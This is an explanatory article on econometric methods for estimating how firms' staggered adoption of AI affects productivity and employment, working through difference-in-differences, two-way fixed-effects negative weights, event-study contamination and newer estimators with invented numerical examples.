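# Measuring the effects of AI adoption on productivity and employment when firms adopt at different dates

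## What is measured when firms adopt AI at different dates

Economists estimate how AI affects a firm's output, productivity and employment by comparing firms that adopted it early with firms that adopted it later or have not adopted it. Recent results on employment conflict. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) found that headcount was about 10 percent higher after adoption at US firms that spent heavily on AI. *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) found a fall of about 8 percent at Danish adopters. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found no change at Danish workplaces that encourage their staff to use chatbots.

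Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences in AI's effects, since the studies cover different firms and different uses of AI, and some may come from the studies' methods. Each figure is the difference between what happened at adopters and what would have happened to them without AI, which has to be estimated because nobody observes it.

### Firms, dates and cohorts

The data are a panel, meaning repeated observations of the same firms. Let y_it be the outcome of firm i in period t, such as its headcount in a given month. The firm's adoption date, g, is the first period in which the study counts it as using AI. Kharazian and colleagues use payment records and set g to the first of three consecutive months in which the firm paid AI vendors at least $100 a month. They count the firm as an adopter from then on, regardless of what it spends later.

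Firms with the same adoption date form a cohort, and economists call adoption staggered when there are several cohorts. Event time, e = t − g, is the number of periods from a firm's adoption date g to the current period t. A firm that adopts in March 2024 is at event time 2 in May 2024 and −2 in January 2024. In January it is a not-yet-adopter, so it can serve as a comparison for firms that adopted in 2023.

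A never-adopter is a firm that does not adopt within the period observed, though it may adopt later. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, a guide for practitioners, use the running example of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme, which states expanded in different years. Their data end in 2019, so states that expanded in 2020, 2021 or 2023 count as "never treated". Similarly, many of the firms now classed as never-adopters of AI will probably adopt it later. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a US Census Bureau survey, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025, with 22 percent expected within six months.

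### The outcome nobody observes

For each firm and period there are two potential outcomes. Y_it(g) is the firm's outcome if it adopts at date g, and Y_it(∞) is its outcome in the same period if it does not adopt at all. The effect of AI on that firm in that period is the difference between them. Since a firm either has adopted or has not, one of the two is always missing, and studies aim at averages over groups of firms instead. The basic average, which Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, made the starting point of their method, is the cohort-period effect:

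ATT(g,t) = E[ Y_t(g) − Y_t(∞) | G = g ]

Here E means the average, G is the firm's actual adoption date, and the bar means "among firms for which". ATT(g,t), the average treatment effect on the treated, is the average effect in period t on the firms that adopted in period g. If one cohort adopts in each of twelve successive quarters, there are 78 such effects by the end of the twelfth quarter: twelve for the first cohort, eleven for the second, and so on down to one.

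The notation assumes that the only adoption that affects a firm's outcome is its own. If a competitor's adoption takes away some of the firm's customers, the value of Y_it(∞) depends on which other firms have adopted.

### Difference-in-differences with two groups and two periods

Difference-in-differences (DiD) uses a comparison group to estimate what adopters' outcomes would have been without AI. In an invented example, one group of firms adopts AI at the start of 2024 and a second group does not adopt. Firms within each group are identical.

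| Employees per firm | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 200 | 216 | +16 |
| Comparison firms | 50 | 56 | +6 |

Comparing the two groups only in 2024 would give an estimated AI effect of 160 jobs per firm, but nearly all of that gap existed before adoption. Comparing the adopters with their own past would give 16, which includes any growth that a good year brought to all firms. DiD subtracts the comparison firms' change from the adopters' change, which gives 16 − 6 = 10. This assumes that without AI the adopters would have grown from 200 to 206 jobs, and it attributes the remaining 10 to adoption.

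That supposition is the parallel-trends assumption: without adoption, the adopters' average outcome would have changed by as much as the comparison firms' did. With s = g − 1 for the last period before adoption,

E[ Y_t(∞) − Y_s(∞) | adopters ] = E[ Y_t(∞) − Y_s(∞) | comparison firms ]

for every period t from g onwards. A short derivation in the survey by de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfoeuille (2022), *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, brings out what depends on it. Add and subtract the adopters' unobserved outcome, and the expected DiD splits into two parts:

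DiD = ATT(g,t) + (adopters' change without AI − comparison firms' change without AI)

The parallel trends assumption sets the bracketed term to zero. If the adopters would have hired 16 people even without AI, the true effect would be zero and the bracketed term would be ten, but the calculation would still give ten.

Assigning firms to adopt AI by lottery would make the bracket zero on average. Here firms choose, so the assumption is a claim about how they choose, as Baker and colleagues point out. It can hold if firms adopt because of lasting traits, such as being large or technical, but is less likely to hold if they adopt because they have just had an unusually good year. The assumption is also harder to satisfy over longer periods, because an estimate of the effect three years after adoption requires that the two groups would have stayed parallel for all three years without adoption.

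Whether the parallel trends assumption holds also depends on the unit of measurement, which matters when adopters are much bigger than other firms. In the table, the adopters grew by 8 percent and the comparison firms by 12 percent. Suppose that growth rates, rather than changes in the number of jobs, would have been equal without AI. Then the adopters would have reached 224 employees each, and AI reduced their employment by eight jobs each. In logarithms, which most of these studies use, the DiD is −3.6 log points (hundredths of a natural-log unit, each close to one percent for small changes). The estimated effect is therefore negative in logs, although it is positive in jobs. Baker and colleagues note that parallel trends generally holds across all such transformations only under strong conditions, such as random adoption, so researchers have to justify the scale they choose.

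DiD needs a second assumption, no anticipation, which means that adoption does not change outcomes before the adoption date, or Y_it(g) = Y_it(∞) for every t before g. Suppose the adopters in the example postponed six hires in 2023 until the new tools were in place. Without that delay they would have had 206 employees in 2023 and, on parallel trends in jobs, 212 in 2024. The true effect in 2024 is then four jobs, but DiD gives ten because the delay lowered the 2023 starting point. When firms react early, it is sensible to date adoption from when they began to react, if the data allow it.

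### The same calculation as a regression

Researchers usually obtain the DiD from a two-way fixed-effects (TWFE) regression:

y_it = a_i + b_t + β·D_it + e_it

D_it equals one if firm i has adopted AI by period t and zero otherwise. Each firm has its own intercept a_i, each period has its own intercept b_t, and e_it is the error term.

The firm intercepts remove every difference between firms that stays fixed throughout the study, such as location or a lasting gap in size or quality of management. The period intercepts remove whatever moves all firms by the same amount, such as a change in interest rates. Jakiela (2026), in *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects*, states the underlying assumption that, without treatment, a unit's expected outcome is the sum of a term for that unit and a term for the period. Anything that does not fit this sum stays in the estimate. If a firm raises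 venture capital, hires forty people and buys an AI subscription in the same month, the regression attributes the hiring to AI, because the new funding is neither a permanent feature of the firm nor a change common to all firms. The regression also attributes the effects of an industry boom to AI if firms in that industry adopt sooner.

With two groups and two periods, β is exactly the DiD. In the invented example, the comparison firms fix the difference between the two period intercepts at 6. The adopters' change of 16 equals 6 + β, so β is 10. Under parallel trends and no anticipation, β therefore estimates the ATT. Baker and colleagues show the match on real data. Subtracting average death rates by hand, they estimate that Medicaid expansion raised deaths by 0.1 per 100,000 adults in its first year. A regression with county and year intercepts gives the same 0.1, with a standard error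 of 3.7, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This equality did much to make the regression popular. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfoeuille found that 26 of 100 highly cited articles published in the *American Economic Review* between 2015 and 2019 used a regression of this kind, often in settings with many groups and many dates. But the equation contains only one effect, β, which is the same for every cohort in every period. That is enough with two groups and two periods, where there is only one effect to estimate, but studies of AI adoption have dozens of effects, which are unlikely to all be equal.

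### Why the effects of AI should vary

Buying an AI subscription changes little until staff learn what the tool is good for and managers rearrange work around it. Kharazian and colleagues estimate that the headcount gap at heavy spenders grows from almost nothing in the month of adoption to 19 log points a year later, though firms that would have grown faster anyway would show the same pattern. Drawbacks can also appear later than benefits. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of open-source software projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, reports faster work in the short term and more complex code in the long term.

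AI tools also change over time, so a firm that adopted in 2019 and one that adopted in 2025 adopted different tools. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, dated adoption from the earnings calls of listed companies, matched 1,296 adopters with similar firms that had not adopted, and split the results at the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Before the release, adoption was associated with annual growth in revenue per employee about 1.4 percentage points lower; afterwards, it was associated with growth about 1.6 points higher. Employment growth was 0.3 points lower before and 0.7 points lower after, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.3, so the difference between the two estimates is too small to establish a change. The shift in the estimate for revenue per employee is harder to attribute to chance, but it cannot be attributed to better tools alone because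 the mix of cohorts behind the two estimates also differs.

Event time is calendar time minus adoption date, so with each year that passes, any cohort of adopters gains a year of experience and the tools also improve by a year. We therefore cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of better tools using one cohort's outcomes alone. Comparing cohorts with equal experience in different years separates the two effects only if early and late adopters are otherwise alike.

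Finally, firms use AI for different things. A company that uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions may need fewer support staff, while one that builds AI into a product it sells may need more engineers and salespeople. Among the adopters in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 percent used AI in three or fewer business functions; 52 percent used it in sales and marketing and 41 percent in information technology. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that larger companies were more likely to expect cuts in routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones were more likely to expect additional technical jobs. These are expectations, but measured productivity gains also differ by firm size. For European firms, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026) reports an average labour productivity gain of 4 percent, concentrated in medium-sized and large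 firms. Results vary at least as much in experiments on single tasks. The review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), *AI and jobs*, reports productivity gains of roughly 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments.

### Which average answers which question

If the effects of AI adoption vary, summarizing them as a single number requires choosing how to average them. Suppose the true effects on employment, in percent, are as follows.

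| Cohort | Number of firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted 2023 | 20 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Adopted 2024 | 80 | – | 0 | 2 |

Callaway and Sant'Anna propose several ways to combine such figures. One is to average each cohort's effects over its own years since adoption, which gives 5 and 1 percent, and then weight the cohorts by their number of firms, for an overall effect of 1.8 percent. Another is to average over all adopters in a given calendar year, which gives 3.6 percent for 2025. A third is to average by event time: 0.2 percent in the year of adoption, 2.4 percent a year later and 10 percent a year after that. All of these are correct averages of the effect on adopters. The jump from 2.4 to 10 percent in the last series occurs partly because the 2024 cohort drops out of the average. The effect for the 2023 cohort, the only one in the final figure, rose from 4 to 10 percent.

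Weighting by size also changes what is measured. An average over firms counts a bakery and a bank equally, while an average over employees mostly reflects the bank. In the Census survey, 18 percent of firms used AI, but those firms accounted for 32 percent of employment. In Baker and colleagues' Medicaid example, the estimate changes from +0.1 to −2.6 deaths per 100,000 when they weight counties by population. They regard the two estimates as answers to different questions, one about the average county and the other about the average adult, so the difference does not suggest that either is fragile.

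None of these averages is the effect on a typical firm if non-adopters are included. The firms with the most to gain may well have adopted first, and the ATT would then overstate what the others would gain by adopting. DiD alone cannot estimate that gain, because the parallel trends assumption only tells us how adopters would have fared without AI.

The effect on the whole economy is even further from what DiD measures. If adopters grow by taking business from the comparison firms, the estimated benefit combines the adopters' gain with the comparison firms' loss, even though total employment may not have changed. Employment can also fall at adopters without changing the total if other firms hire the workers, which is how Bonin and colleagues reconcile their 8 percent decline with the absence of any visible aggregate effect in Denmark. If AI changes hiring equally at adopters and non-adopters,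 the period intercepts absorb the whole effect and none of it appears in β.

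## What a two-way fixed-effects regression averages

A TWFE regression reduces all the cohort-period effects to one coefficient, β. Under parallel trends and no anticipation, β is a weighted sum of those effects. The weights depend only on the adoption dates, so a researcher can calculate them before looking at outcomes. Some weights can be negative, and β can then have the opposite sign to every effect in the sum.

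### Where the weights come from

Call one firm in one period a cell. To find the weight on each cell, regress the adoption indicator D_it on the firm and period intercepts and keep the residual, r_it, which is the part of adoption that the intercepts fail to predict. In a balanced panel, where every firm appears in every period, Jakiela gives it as

r_it = D_it − p_i − q_t + s

Here p_i is the share of periods in which firm i counts as an adopter, q_t is the share of firms that have adopted by period t, and s is the share of all cells in which a firm has adopted.

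By a standard result in regression algebra, the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, β equals the slope from a regression of the outcome on this residual alone:

β = Σ r_it·y_it / Σ r_it²

Both sums run over all cells. Under the two assumptions, the expected outcome in a cell is the sum of a firm term, a period term and, if the firm has adopted AI, the effect of AI, τ_it. The residuals sum to zero over each firm's periods and over all firms in each period, so the firm and period terms cancel out of the numerator. This leaves the sum of r_it·τ_it over the cells in which the firm has adopted.

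The denominator simplifies too. D_it is the residual plus the part that the intercepts predict, and multiplying that predicted part by r_it and summing over all cells gives zero. So Σ r_it² equals Σ r_it·D_it, which is just the sum of the residuals over adopters' cells. In expectation, then,

β = Σ w_it·τ_it, where w_it = r_it / (sum of r over adopters' cells)

This is the result that de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, proved for any pattern of adoption. The weights sum to one by construction, so if none of them is negative, β must lie between the smallest and the largest effect. (Jakiela states the opposite on both points, which seems to be a slip.)

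### Two firms and three periods

The smallest case in which the regression goes wrong has two firms and three periods. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfoeuille work through it in their survey and credit it to Kirill Borusyak and Xavier Jaravel. The early firm adopts in period 2 and the late firm in period 3. E2 and E3 are the effects on the early firm in periods 2 and 3, and L3 is the effect on the late firm in period 3. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises a firm's output by 2 percent in the period of adoption and by 8 percent one period later. Three of the six cells are adopters' cells, so s is 1/2.

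| Cell | D | p | q | Residual r | Weight | True effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early firm, period 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | −1/6 | – | – |
| Early firm, period 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Early firm, period 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | −1/6 | −1/2 | 8 |
| Late firm, period 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | – | – |
| Late firm, period 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | −1/3 | – | – |
| Late firm, period 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2 |

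The residuals in the three adopters' cells sum to 1/3. Dividing each of them by 1/3 gives the weights, and

β = E2 − 0.5·E3 + 0.5·L3 = 2 − 4 + 1 = −1

Every effect is positive and their mean is 4 percent, but the regression estimates −1 percent. With more data of the same kind, such as a thousand early adopters and a thousand late ones, the estimate would be more precise but still centered on −1 percent.

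The problem arises in the early firm's third period. The firm is an adopter in two-thirds of the periods, and every firm is an adopter by period 3, so the intercepts predict an adoption level of 2/3 + 1 − 1/2, or 7/6. Actual adoption cannot exceed one, so the cell has less adoption than predicted, and the regression treats it as part of the comparison group.

An adopter's cell gets a negative weight whenever p_i + q_t is greater than 1 + s. This can happen in the later periods of early adopters, in panels where most firms end up adopting. If every firm has adopted by the final period, the condition for that period reduces to p_i > s, so every firm that adopted earlier than average gets a negative weight. The negative weights therefore fall on firms that have used AI the longest, where one would look for its full effect.

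A longer record before adoption makes the problem smaller. With ten more pre-adoption periods in the example, the weight on E3 shrinks from −1/2 to −1/12 and β rises to 1.5 percent. Including firms that never adopt helps more. With one such firm added to the original three periods, the weights on E2, E3 and L3 become 0.5, 0 and 0.5. β is then 2 percent, which has the right sign but is still half the true mean, because E3, the largest effect, gets no weight.

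As the number of never-adopters grows further, the weights approach 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and β approaches 3.5 rather than 4. With so many never-adopters, each adopting firm's total weight is proportional to p_i(1 − p_i), which is highest for firms that adopt halfway through the panel and is the same here for both firms. The early firm's weight is split between two cells and the late firm's falls on one, so the late firm's cell gets twice the weight of each of the early firm's cells, which few people would choose.

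### The comparisons inside the coefficient

The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon found the same problem another way, by proving that with staggered adoption, β is a weighted average of two-group, two-period DiDs, all with positive weights. The two-firm example has two such DiDs, each with a weight of one half.

One is a clean comparison. Between periods 1 and 2 the early firm adopts and the late firm does not, so under parallel trends the DiD recovers E2, or 2 percent. The other is an already-treated comparison. Between periods 2 and 3 the late firm adopts, and the early firm, which has been using AI all along, serves as its control. Under parallel trends this DiD gives

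L3 − (E3 − E2) = 2 − (8 − 2) = −4

The late firm gained 2 percent from AI, but the early firm's gain grew by 6 points over the same period. The calculation subtracts that growth as if it would have happened to the late firm without AI, which gives −4. The average of 2 and −4 is −1, as before.

With the never-adopter in the sample there are four types of comparison:

| Comparison | Estimate (%) | Weight |
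|---|---|---|
| Early firm against never-adopter | 5 | 1/3 |
| Late firm against never-adopter | 2 | 1/3 |
| Early firm against late firm, before the late firm adopts | 2 | 1/6 |
| Late firm against early firm, after the early firm has adopted | −4 | 1/6 |

These average to 2, which matches the earlier figure. E3 has a weight of zero because it enters positively when the early firm is compared with the never-adopter and negatively when the early firm is a control, and the two contributions cancel out.

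A regression can therefore include comparisons that use already-treated groups as controls without giving any effect a negative weight. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfoeuille give an example from the state-level data in Goodman-Bacon's own application. When they kept only the first ten years and dropped states that had the policy throughout, these comparisons made up 6 percent of the total, but no effect had a negative weight. With three or more distinct groups, β can be split into DiDs in more than one way, and other splits rely less on already-treated controls. The share of such comparisons is therefore best read as a warning, because it is always at least as large as the negative weights.

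### When the regression is safe, and which way it errs

When all adopters start on the same date and some firms never adopt, the TWFE coefficient β is the ATT, however much the effects vary. All adopters have the same p_i and all periods after adoption have the same q_t, so the residual is the same in every adopter's post-adoption cell, and these cells get equal weight. β is also the ATT when every effect is the same, because any weights that sum to one then give the right answer.

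β also equals the ATT under the weaker condition that the effects and the weights are uncorrelated across adopters' cells. The gap between β and the ATT is the covariance between the effects and the weights across those cells, once the weights are rescaled to average one. But the weights are low for early adopters and for late periods, and there is little reason to expect the effects of AI to be unrelated to when a firm adopted or to the period.

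Applying β = E2 − 0.5·E3 + 0.5·L3 to other invented effects gives an idea of the possible errors:

| How the effects behave | E2 | E3 | L3 | Mean | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains grow with experience | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| Gains fade with experience | 8 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 11 |
| Gains grow because tools improve | 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Gains differ by firm but are steady | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Losses grow with experience | −2 | −8 | −2 | −4 | 1 |

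β is lower when gains grow and higher when they fade. In this example, fading gains push it above all of the true effects. When the gains grow only because the tools improve, β equals E2. Better tools raise the output of the late firm and its control by the same amount, so the improvement cancels out.

If effects differ between firms but each firm's effect is constant over time, staggered adoption produces no negative weights. β then lies between the smallest and largest effects, though it need not equal their mean. This holds only if D stays at one after a firm adopts. If a study sets D back to zero when a firm cancels its subscription, β can again put negative weight on some firms' effects, even though those effects don't change over time.

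The last row of the table matters most for the dispute about jobs. If AI leads firms to cut staff gradually, a TWFE regression can still produce a positive estimate of adoption's effect on employment. The regression alone could therefore cause the conflicting signs across studies, without any real difference between the firms.

How likely that is depends on the sample. In a balanced panel that ends with 18 percent of firms using AI, the share in the Census survey, q_t never exceeds 0.18, so a cell could have a negative weight only if its firm had used AI for more than 82 percent of the panel. Few firms would meet this condition in a panel that starts well before ChatGPT. Sign reversal is a much more serious risk in samples of adopters only, where the estimate relies on differences in timing, and in industries where nearly every firm has adopted. In broad samples, the average is more likely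 to give too little weight to long experience with AI.

### Checking a regression

Researchers can check for negative weights by computing the weights from the adoption dates alone. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfoeuille's twowayfeweights package does this in Stata and R. Both the share of adopters' cells with negative weights and the sum of those weights are worth reporting, because many tiny negative weights distort the estimate less than a few large ones. In the two-firm example, one cell in three has a negative weight, and the sum is −0.5.

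Jakiela applies the check to 18 African countries that abolished primary-school fees between 1994 and 2019. No country in the sample kept its fees, so nearly all the observations are treated by the end. When the outcome is enrolment, 66 of the 277 treated country-years (about 24 percent) have negative weights. Two-thirds of these are from the four countries that abolished fees in the 1990s, and all are from 2006 or later.

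Negative weights cause no bias if the effects are equal, so Jakiela treats them as a reason to look further. Her estimates suggest that free schooling raised enrolment by about 20 percentage points. The estimate for primary school completion was 7 points and statistically insignificant (p = 0.13). She expects the bias to be worse for completion because the effect on completion grows over time. Children can enrol as soon as fees disappear, but completion rises only as successive classes reach the final year. The effect of AI adoption on headcount may well grow over time too, if firms adjust their staffing through gradual hiring and attrition.

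Jakiela proposes testing whether the effects are equal by removing the firm and period averages from the outcome, as the regression does for adoption, and plotting the outcome residual against the adoption residual. If parallel trends holds and every effect equals δ, the outcome residual is δ times the adoption residual, plus noise. The points should then lie along one straight line, with the same slope for adopters' cells and all other cells.

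The two-firm example clearly fails this test. The early firm has an adoption residual of −1/6 in both period 1 and period 3, so its outcome residuals should also match, but they are −1.33 and 1.67. In real data, noise can hide this pattern, and Jakiela warns that the test may lack the power to detect unequal effects. Firms on different trends would also produce a failure, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that effects are unequal.

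De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille offer a different measure: how much the effects would have to vary for the ATT to have the opposite sign to β. The covariance formula above implies that the smallest standard deviation of the effects that would allow this is the absolute value of β divided by the standard deviation of the rescaled weights. For the two-firm example this is 1/1.87, or about 0.5 percentage points. The true effects of 2, 8 and 2 have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so the negative sign is unreliable. A researcher would not know the true standard deviation, but could judge whether effects that differ by half a point are plausible. In one of the two published applications that de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille re-estimated, an estimator that allows for varying effects gave the opposite sign to TWFE.

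Researchers often compare β with a heterogeneity-robust estimate as a further check. *Why not two-way fixed effects*, a guide to one program that produces such estimates, attributes any difference between the two to contamination from using already-treated units as comparisons. This is slightly overstated, because the two can also differ when no weight is negative, as the figures of 3.5 and 4 in the example with many never-adopters show. The guide is right that changing how the standard errors are computed cannot fix the problem, because the problem is in the estimate itself.

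Jakiela also suggests dropping the last periods, when most units are treated. In the two-firm example, dropping period 3 leaves only the clean comparison, and β is 2 percent, the correct value of E2. For AI, however, the last periods contain the longest experience and the newest tools. Dropping them makes the regression reliable, but it no longer measures the effects most people are asking about.

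### When adoption is a share or a score

So far D has been zero or one. Many AI studies use a finer measure, such as the share of firms in a country that use AI or a score for how deeply a company has adopted it. Negative weights are more likely in these designs, and they can appear even if all firms adopt on the same date and each effect stays constant over time.

Suppose, in another invented example, that the share of firms using AI rises from zero to 20 percent in country A and from zero to 10 percent in country B. AI raises productivity at adopting firms by 4 percent in A and by 10 percent in B. If all firms are the same size, national productivity rises by 0.8 percent in A and by 1.0 percent in B. With two countries and two periods, β is the difference in productivity growth divided by the difference in adoption growth:

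β = (0.8 − 1.0) / (0.20 − 0.10) = −2

AI helped in both countries, but the coefficient implies that it did harm. In this example, β equals twice A's effect minus B's, because B serves as the control although it has adopted too. If the effects were 10 percent in A and 4 percent in B, β would be 16 percent. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfoeuille report that in two published studies with treatments of this kind, one of them on the number of newspapers in US counties, more than half of the effects had negative weights. In one of the two, the negative weights summed to −2.26.

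A study published in 2026 by Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce and industry, raises these questions. Colajanni's *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* used a fixed-effects regression to relate labour productivity to AI adoption across European countries from 2021 to 2025. The relationship was positive and statistically significant. Among the technologies considered, AI-based image recognition and process automation had the strongest links with productivity. Among business functions, the link was most visible in marketing and sales.

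The abstract describes only a relationship, which is more accurate than the title's reference to effects. The regression has intercepts for countries and years, so a positive coefficient means that productivity rose more where adoption rose more. Neither lasting differences between countries nor a shock common to all of Europe can explain it.

Such a coefficient does not measure the gain a firm should expect from adopting AI. If the benefits are larger in the countries where adoption grew fastest, the coefficient can exceed the gain in every country, as the figure of 16 does. It also does not separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at different speeds in different countries between 2021 and 2025, a period that included the recovery from the pandemic and a large rise in energy prices. Firms may also have adopted AI because they were already doing well.

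The ranking of technologies needs similar caution. Firms that buy image recognition often buy other AI tools as well, so if a regression includes one technology at a time, its coefficient includes part of the others' effects. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfoeuille show that including all the technologies at once does not fully solve the problem. Each coefficient is then a weighted sum of that technology's own effects, with weights that sum to one, plus weighted sums of the other technologies' effects, with weights that sum to zero. These extra terms vanish if each of the other technologies has the same effect everywhere, but otherwise they generally remain.

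*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) has the same problem at the company level. It scores each company's AI adoption each year and estimates a separate coefficient for each level of the score above the lowest, with company and year intercepts. The coefficient for a high level can therefore include some of the effect of a middle level.

Another version of the study's regression uses separate year intercepts for each sector, which removes shocks common to a whole industry. As the study acknowledges, this does not remove changes specific to one firm. It could also make the weights worse, because the regression then compares companies only with others in their sector. In a sector such as technology, almost every large company may have adopted AI, leaving few controls without it.

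### Leads and lags

If one coefficient hides how the effect develops, an obvious response is to estimate one for each event time. Economists call this an event-study regression:

y_it = a_i + b_t + Σ β_k·1[t − g_i = k] + e_it

The term 1[t − g_i = k] equals one when firm i is k periods from its adoption date. The sum leaves out k = −1, the period just before adoption, which serves as the baseline. The coefficients for k ≥ 0, the lags, should show how the effect of AI changes as firms gain experience with it. Those for k ≤ −2, the leads, should show any pre-trend, and researchers routinely cite leads close to zero as support for parallel trends.

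The event-study regression solves part of the problem, because it correctly estimates effects that grow with experience as long as they follow the same path in every cohort. In the earlier example with an early firm, a late firm and a never-adopter, the effect is 2 and then 8 percent for the early firm and 2 percent for the late firm. The regression correctly gives zero for the lead, 2 percent in the period of adoption and 8 percent one period later.

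Differences between cohorts are an obstacle. Abraham and Sun (2018), in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, proved that the coefficient for one event time also picks up effects from other event times. (The published version of 2021 lists them as Sun and Abraham.) Under parallel trends, each lag is a weighted sum of the cohorts' effects at that event time, with weights that sum to one, plus a weighted sum of their effects at every other event time, with weights that sum to zero. The leads contain stray terms of the second sort too. For the three firms, solving the regression gives

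β_0 = 0.5·E2 + 0.5·L3

β_1 = E3 − 0.1·(E2 − L3)

β_−2 = 0.4·(E2 − L3)

β_−2 should measure what happened before adoption, but its expression depends on how the effects after adoption differ between cohorts. They would differ, for example, if the late firm adopted a better generation of tools and immediately gained 7 percent, compared with 2 percent for the early firm.

| Event time | −2 | −1 (baseline) | 0 | 1 |
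|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms gain 2% on adoption | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Late firm gains 7% on adoption | −2 | 0 | 4.5 | 8.5 |

No firm in the example was growing before adoption, but in the bottom row adopters seem to have grown by 2 percent in the period before they adopted. A reader would probably conclude that successful firms choose AI. The apparent growth arises because the regression forces the effect in the period of adoption to be the same for both firms. It makes up part of the difference between them by shifting the period intercepts, and the lead coefficient absorbs the shift.

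The error can also hide a real pre-trend. If the late firm had shrunk by 2 percent relative to the never-adopter between periods 1 and 2, the true lead would be +2, the stray term would be −2, and the graph would be flat. So when cohorts differ, the leads from this regression are not reliable evidence about parallel trends, whether they are flat or sloping. AI cohorts probably do differ, given how much the tools have changed, and Rice and Guerrini's estimates from before and after ChatGPT are consistent with that.

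A large control group reduces the problem but does not remove it. With equal numbers of early and late adopters and unlimited never-adopters, the factor in β_−2 falls from 0.4 to 0.25, so the false lead is still −1.25. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (2021), which also uses an example with early, late and never adopters over three periods, notes that randomising adoption dates may remove negative weights on a coefficient's own effects but does not remove contamination from other event times. How much this matters in practice varies. When Abraham and Sun studied the economic consequences of going into hospital, the usual regression and their own alternative gave substantially different results.

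### What is lost without never-adopters

If every firm in the sample eventually adopts, an event-study regression cannot identify a linear trend in its coefficients, because event time k is calendar time t minus the firm's adoption date g_i. Adding c·(k + 1) to each coefficient, for any constant c, tilts the whole path around the baseline at k = −1. This adds c·t − c·(g_i − 1) to the fitted values. Subtracting c·t from the period intercepts and adding c·(g_i − 1) to the firm intercepts cancels the change exactly, so the regression fits the data equally well.

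For the early and late firms alone, with the original effects, all of these paths fit equally well:

| Event time | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True path | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Tilted up (c = 2) | −2 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Tilted down (c = −4) | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Without firms that never adopt, a growing gain and a loss that fades to zero fit the data equally well. Never-adopters have no event time, so their outcomes pin down the period intercepts, which then cannot shift to offset a linear trend added to the effects across event time.

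Without firms that never adopt, researchers have to add a restriction, and software may do this without warning by dropping a second coefficient. Setting the lead at −2 to zero recovers the true path here only because there was no pre-trend. Researchers also can't test for a steady pre-trend afterward, because the restriction already sets it to zero.

That restriction would still not be enough if cohorts differ. In period 3 both firms have adopted, so the data contain only the difference between L3 and E3. Getting from the already-treated comparison of −4 to the early firm's gain of 8 percent requires assuming that the late firm's gain on adoption was the same 2 percent as the early firm's. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfoeuille point out that if cohorts may differ freely, parallel trends allows estimates only up to the last period in which some firm has yet to adopt. In this example, only E2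 can be estimated.

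## Estimators that compare adopters only with firms not yet using AI

With staggered adoption, a TWFE regression uses firms that have already adopted AI as controls and weights the comparisons in a way the researcher does not choose. The newer estimators first estimate an effect for each cohort in each period, comparing adopters only with firms that have not yet adopted. They then average these effects with weights the researcher can choose. They still require parallel trends and no anticipation.

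The three-firm example from the previous section is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that, without AI, each firm's output would grow by 3 log points between periods 1 and 2 and by 1 point between periods 2 and 3. AI adds 2 and then 8 points for the early firm, and 2 points for the late firm. Output, in log points above an arbitrary base, is then:

| Firm | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
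| Early firm (adopts in period 2) | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| Late firm (adopts in period 3) | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Never-adopter | 0 | 3 | 4 |

### One difference-in-differences per cohort and period

Callaway and Sant'Anna need each firm's outcomes and its adoption date. For cohort g in period t, they take the cohort's average change since g − 1, the last period before adoption, and subtract the comparison firms' change over the same periods:

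ATT(g,t) = E[ Y_t − Y_(g−1) | G = g ] − E[ Y_t − Y_(g−1) | comparison firms ]

With the never-adopter as the comparison, the early firm's effect is (15 − 10) − (3 − 0) = 2 in period 2 and (22 − 10) − (4 − 0) = 8 in period 3. The late firm's effect in period 3 is (11 − 8) − (4 − 3) = 2. These are the true effects. TWFE averaged them to 2, with no weight on the early firm's effect of 8.

The comparison group can also include firms that have not yet adopted, such as the late firm in period 2. The larger group usually makes the estimates more precise, but the later adopters must then be on parallel trends too. For AI, that assumption may be easier to defend for later adopters than for firms that never adopt, because next year's adopters probably resemble this year's more closely.

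Without the firm that never adopts, the late firm is the only possible control. The method then recovers only the early firm's effect of 2 in period 2, for the reason given in the previous section.

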